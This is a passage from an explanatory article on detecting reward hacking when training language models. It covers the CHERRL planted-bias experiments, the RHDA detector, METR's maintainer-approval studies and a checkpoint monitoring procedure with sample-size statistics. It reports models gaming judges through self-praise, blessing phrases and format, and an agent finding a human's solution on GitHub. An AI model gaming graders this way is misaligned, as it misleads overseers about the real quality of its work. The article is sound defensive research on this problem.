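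Nearly every result comes from a single run. In the one repeat, the 4B model with half the criteria left out averaged 26.2% on medical questions in one run and 23.1% in the other, compared with 23.2% in the run without dropout. The 8B model's 2-point gain in medicine could therefore be chance, but the 7-point gain in science is more convincing.

Dropout also seems to have reduced narrowing. From step 300 to step 600 of the science runs, the model's entropy, a measure of how unpredictable its next token is, averaged 0.347 with dropout and 0.295 without. Under ordinary training, the model had gamed the judge and its answers had moved towards one template. Entropy doesn't measure how many kinds of answer the model gives, so it is only indirect evidence of variety.

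### Testing a detector with planted biases

An ordinary training run has no record of when gaming began, so researchers can't easily check whether a detector raised the alarm at the right time. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, get round this by planting a known bias. In their test environment, CHERRL, the reward is

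r = r_clean + 0.5b,

where r_clean is an ordinary judge's score and b is 1 if a second judge finds a planted feature in the answer and 0 if not. The features were certain words, blessing phrases, praise for the answer itself and a particular format. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B with each feature on two datasets, VerInstruct (following instructions) and HealthBench (medical advice).

The model learned to exploit the bonus in six of the eight runs. In the self-praise run on HealthBench, a medical benchmark, its score fell from 42.8 to 36.1, whereas training without a planted bias raised it to 47.4. Wang, Hao and colleagues dated the start of gaming to the first step at which the average bonus and the share of top-scoring answers containing the feature both passed set thresholds. They tried 12 combinations of thresholds and used the most common result.

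Gaming began as early as step 68 and as late as step 478. It began earlier when the feature already tended to accompany good answers, probably because training reinforced the two together. A team that checks only the first few hundred steps could therefore miss gaming that starts later.

Their detector, RHDA, is a language-model agent that searches the training log for the onset. It has access to the prompts, answers, total scores and rubrics, but not the separate bonus. It compares early answers with late ones, proposes a trick the model may have learned, counts how often the trick occurs and narrows down when it took hold. The table compares RHDA with a simpler monitor that used the same underlying model to read three answers at each of 16 evenly spaced steps.

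| Run | Onset (range across thresholds) | RHDA | Simple monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| VerInstruct, certain words | 116 (115–161) | 132 | 169 |
| VerInstruct, format | 301 (301–443) | 383 | 283 |
| VerInstruct, self-praise | 478 (478–492) | 482 | 332 |
| HealthBench, blessing phrases | 68 (68–79) | 75 | missed |
| HealthBench, certain words | 91 (91–95) | 86 | missed |
| HealthBench, self-praise | 460 (460–466) | 454 | missed |

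RHDA was off by 20 steps on average. Claude Code, a general coding agent, found gaming in all six runs when it used the same underlying model, but was off by 33 steps. Both agents could compare answers across the whole run, while the simple monitor judged each step in isolation. Comparison matters because a polite closing phrase, for example, looks suspicious only when it spreads to most answers.

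RHDA analysed complete logs after training had ended, so it could start from late answers in which the trick was obvious. Live monitoring would be harder. All six runs contained gaming, so the table does not give a false-alarm rate. Each run also had only one planted bias with a fixed bonus, whereas a real judge may have several overlapping biases.

### Human acceptance as a grader

For code, the most relevant held-out grader is someone who has to maintain it. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, has twice compared test results with judgements of whether a project could accept the code. METR's *Research Update* (2025) covers 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. An agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the original developers' tests on 38% of its attempts. METR's staff then examined 15 of the submissions in detail and found that none was ready to merge into the project.

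Four of the 15 submissions had passed every test. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three had formatting or type errors, and one did not implement the main function correctly. METR's staff estimated that these four would take an average of 26 minutes each to repair, compared with about 1.3 hours for a developer to complete one of the tasks from scratch. Four submissions are too few for a reliable rate, and the staff were not the projects' maintainers.

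In METR's much stronger follow-up, *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 pull requests (proposed changes to the code) by five models, without knowing whether a person or a model had written them. They also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted, and approved only 68%. METR therefore divided each model's approval rate by 0.68, so a model with 34% approval would score 50%. After this adjustment, the approval rate was on average 24 percentage points below the test pass rate, with a standard error of 2.7. Roughly half of the changes that passed the tests would not have been merged.

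This gap is not evidence of gaming, because the tests never covered documentation or style and the models had one attempt with no chance to respond to a reviewer. But it shows what a model could sacrifice if developers rewarded it only for passing tests. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4, the number of changes that passed the tests rose from 51 to 60, but the approval rate barely moved, mostly because maintainers objected to the quality of the extra changes.

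To detect gaming, a team needs to know whether the gap between test results and approval is growing. METR estimated that approval improved 9.6 points a year more slowly than test results (standard error 5.5). When METR included only models that had led the field at their release, the difference shrank to 4.1 points (standard error 12.1). There is therefore good evidence of a gap but only weak evidence that it is growing. The newest model included was Claude Sonnet 4.5, and later ones may do better.

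Human graders also have limits, since they rejected nearly a third of the changes that their own projects had accepted. The 68% figure comes from only 47 changes, so its margin of error is about 13 points.

### A monitoring procedure

A team training a coding model to pass tests and score well on maintainability could combine the methods above as follows. The thresholds are reasonable starting points but have not been tested.

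Before training, the team sets aside four things:

1. **Task families.** Hold out whole repositories or types of problem. If near-copies of a held-out task remain in the training set, the model can pass it from memory.
2. **Analyser rules.** Leave some rules out of the reward and count their warnings separately. The held-out rules have to detect different faults from the rewarded ones. Pylint's *C0501* and Ruff's *SIM110* flag the same loop in `all_even`, so it would be pointless to reward one and hold out the other.
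3. **Future change requests.** For each held-out task, write a later requirement, such as making `all_even` accept nested lists. At each checkpoint, have one fixed agent make that change to the new model's program, and run tests on the result. Because the agent stays the same, a change in its success rate reflects the code it was given.
4. **A sealed set.** Keep a further set of tasks that nobody uses until the end, to compare the final model with the original at the same number of calls per task.

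At each checkpoint, the team logs:

| Measurement | What it can reveal |
|---|---|
| The optimised score and each of its parts | A rise in style that hides a fall in correctness |
| Pass rate on the held-out tasks, always the same ones | Loss of general ability |
| Warnings from the held-out rules | Fixes that satisfy only the rewarded rules |
| Success on the future change requests | Code that scores well but is hard to change |
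| Grades from a judge in another model family | Exploitation of the training judge |
| Program length, empty programs and answers that hit the length limit | Trivial or padded output |
| Number of approaches among equal-sized samples of correct programs | Narrowing |
| A sample of complete outputs | Tricks that no other measurement covers |

People should also read some of the saved outputs, ideally without knowing which checkpoint they come from.

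The team should stop training at once if it sees certain results, such as a sudden rise in empty programs or in programs that contain the expected test answers. It should also stop if the optimised score is still rising but a held-out measure has dropped more than three standard errors below an earlier checkpoint. It can then return to the checkpoint before the drop. If the drop is smaller, at two standard errors for two checkpoints in a row, the team should pause training and test again on fresh tasks. If the held-out measures have only levelled off, the team may be wasting computing time, but it has no evidence of harm.

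If the number of approaches falls but pass rates and change requests do not get worse, the fall is a reason to stop optimising only for a team that relies on repeated sampling or on several first designs.

### How many tasks a checkpoint needs

A held-out set has to be large enough to distinguish a real fall from chance. Suppose a model passes 60% of 500 tasks at one checkpoint and 55% of a different 500 at the next. The standard error of the difference is

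√(0.60 × 0.40/500 + 0.55 × 0.45/500) = 0.031,

or 3.1 percentage points. The fall of 5 points is therefore only 1.6 standard errors, too little to justify stopping.

Using the same 500 tasks at both checkpoints usually gives a clearer answer. Tasks that the model passes both times, or fails both times, then say nothing about the change and drop out of the comparison. If b tasks went from pass to fail and c went from fail to pass, the change is (b − c)/n, and its standard error is

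√(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n.

In each row of the next table, the pass rate falls from 60% to 55%.

| Pass to fail | Fail to pass | Standard error | Size of the fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 135 | 110 | 3.1 points | 1.6 standard errors |
| 100 | 75 | 2.6 points | 1.9 standard errors |
| 45 | 20 | 1.6 points | 3.1 standard errors |

The first row shows what we would expect if a task's result at one checkpoint did not help predict its result at the next. In practice, tasks that are hard or easy tend to stay that way, so fewer results change. In the last row, the 500 paired tasks are as informative as about 1,900 unpaired tasks at each checkpoint. Running each task several times helps further, because a model that passes a task half the time will often switch between pass and fail by chance.

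Related tasks reduce the precision further. Suppose the 500 tasks come from 25 repositories with 20 tasks each, and the changes within a repository have a correlation of 0.05. The variance grows by a factor of 1 + 19 × 0.05, or 1.95, so the fall in the last row is 2.2 standard errors instead of 3.1. Adding tasks from new repositories would improve precision more than adding tasks from the same ones.

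Frequent checks also produce false alarms. A run of 600 steps with a check every 20 has 30 checks. If nothing is wrong and the checks are independent, the chance of seeing at least one fall of two standard errors or more is about 50%, compared with about 4% for three standard errors. These figures are approximate because successive checkpoints share tasks and much of their training. Falls measured from the best checkpoint so far also tend to look too large unless adjusted for luck, because the best result is probably partly lucky. A second test on fresh tasks avoids this problem.

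### What held-out graders miss

A second judge may reward the same habits as the first. In CHERRL, the VerInstruct run with a planted bias towards self-praise lowered the model's strict score for following instructions from 31.7 to 23.7. Yet the model scored 10.5 on Arena-Hard, a general benchmark judged by a language model, compared with 10.3 before training and 8.5 after training without a planted bias. Wang, Hao and colleagues suspect that such judges reward some of the habits the models had learned. The differences on Arena-Hard are small, and the self-praise run on HealthBench did lower the Arena-Hard score. But a team that saw only the VerInstruct model's Arena-Hard result would have noticed no problem. Judges from different companies can also reward the same habits, so at least one held-out grader should work in another way, for example by running code.

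Held-out tasks also become less independent with use, sometimes because solutions leak directly. In its 2025 study, METR had to exclude several runs because the agent had found the human developer's solution on GitHub. According to Baker (2026), in *Passing tests are not enough*, OpenAI has argued that contamination now limits how well SWE-bench Verified measures progress. METR took its later tasks from that benchmark.

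A set can also leak when nobody sees its contents. The students in the study by Smith and colleagues learned only how many of the instructor's tests they had passed, but they could resubmit as often as they liked, and their programs still overfitted. Developers do something similar when they try 20 versions of a reward and keep the one with the best held-out result. If all 20 models have a true pass rate of 60%, the best will score about 64% on a set of 500 tasks by luck alone. A team therefore has to replace held-out tasks from time to time, and the sealed set is reliable only the first time it is used to make a decision.

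Tests, judges and maintainers that mark outputs one at a time cannot detect narrowing, however accurate they are. Bajaj distinguishes failures that no available signal could reveal from those that a team misses because it has not set up the right measurement. Narrowing is usually the second kind, since the outputs are already in the log and the team only has to compare them with one another.
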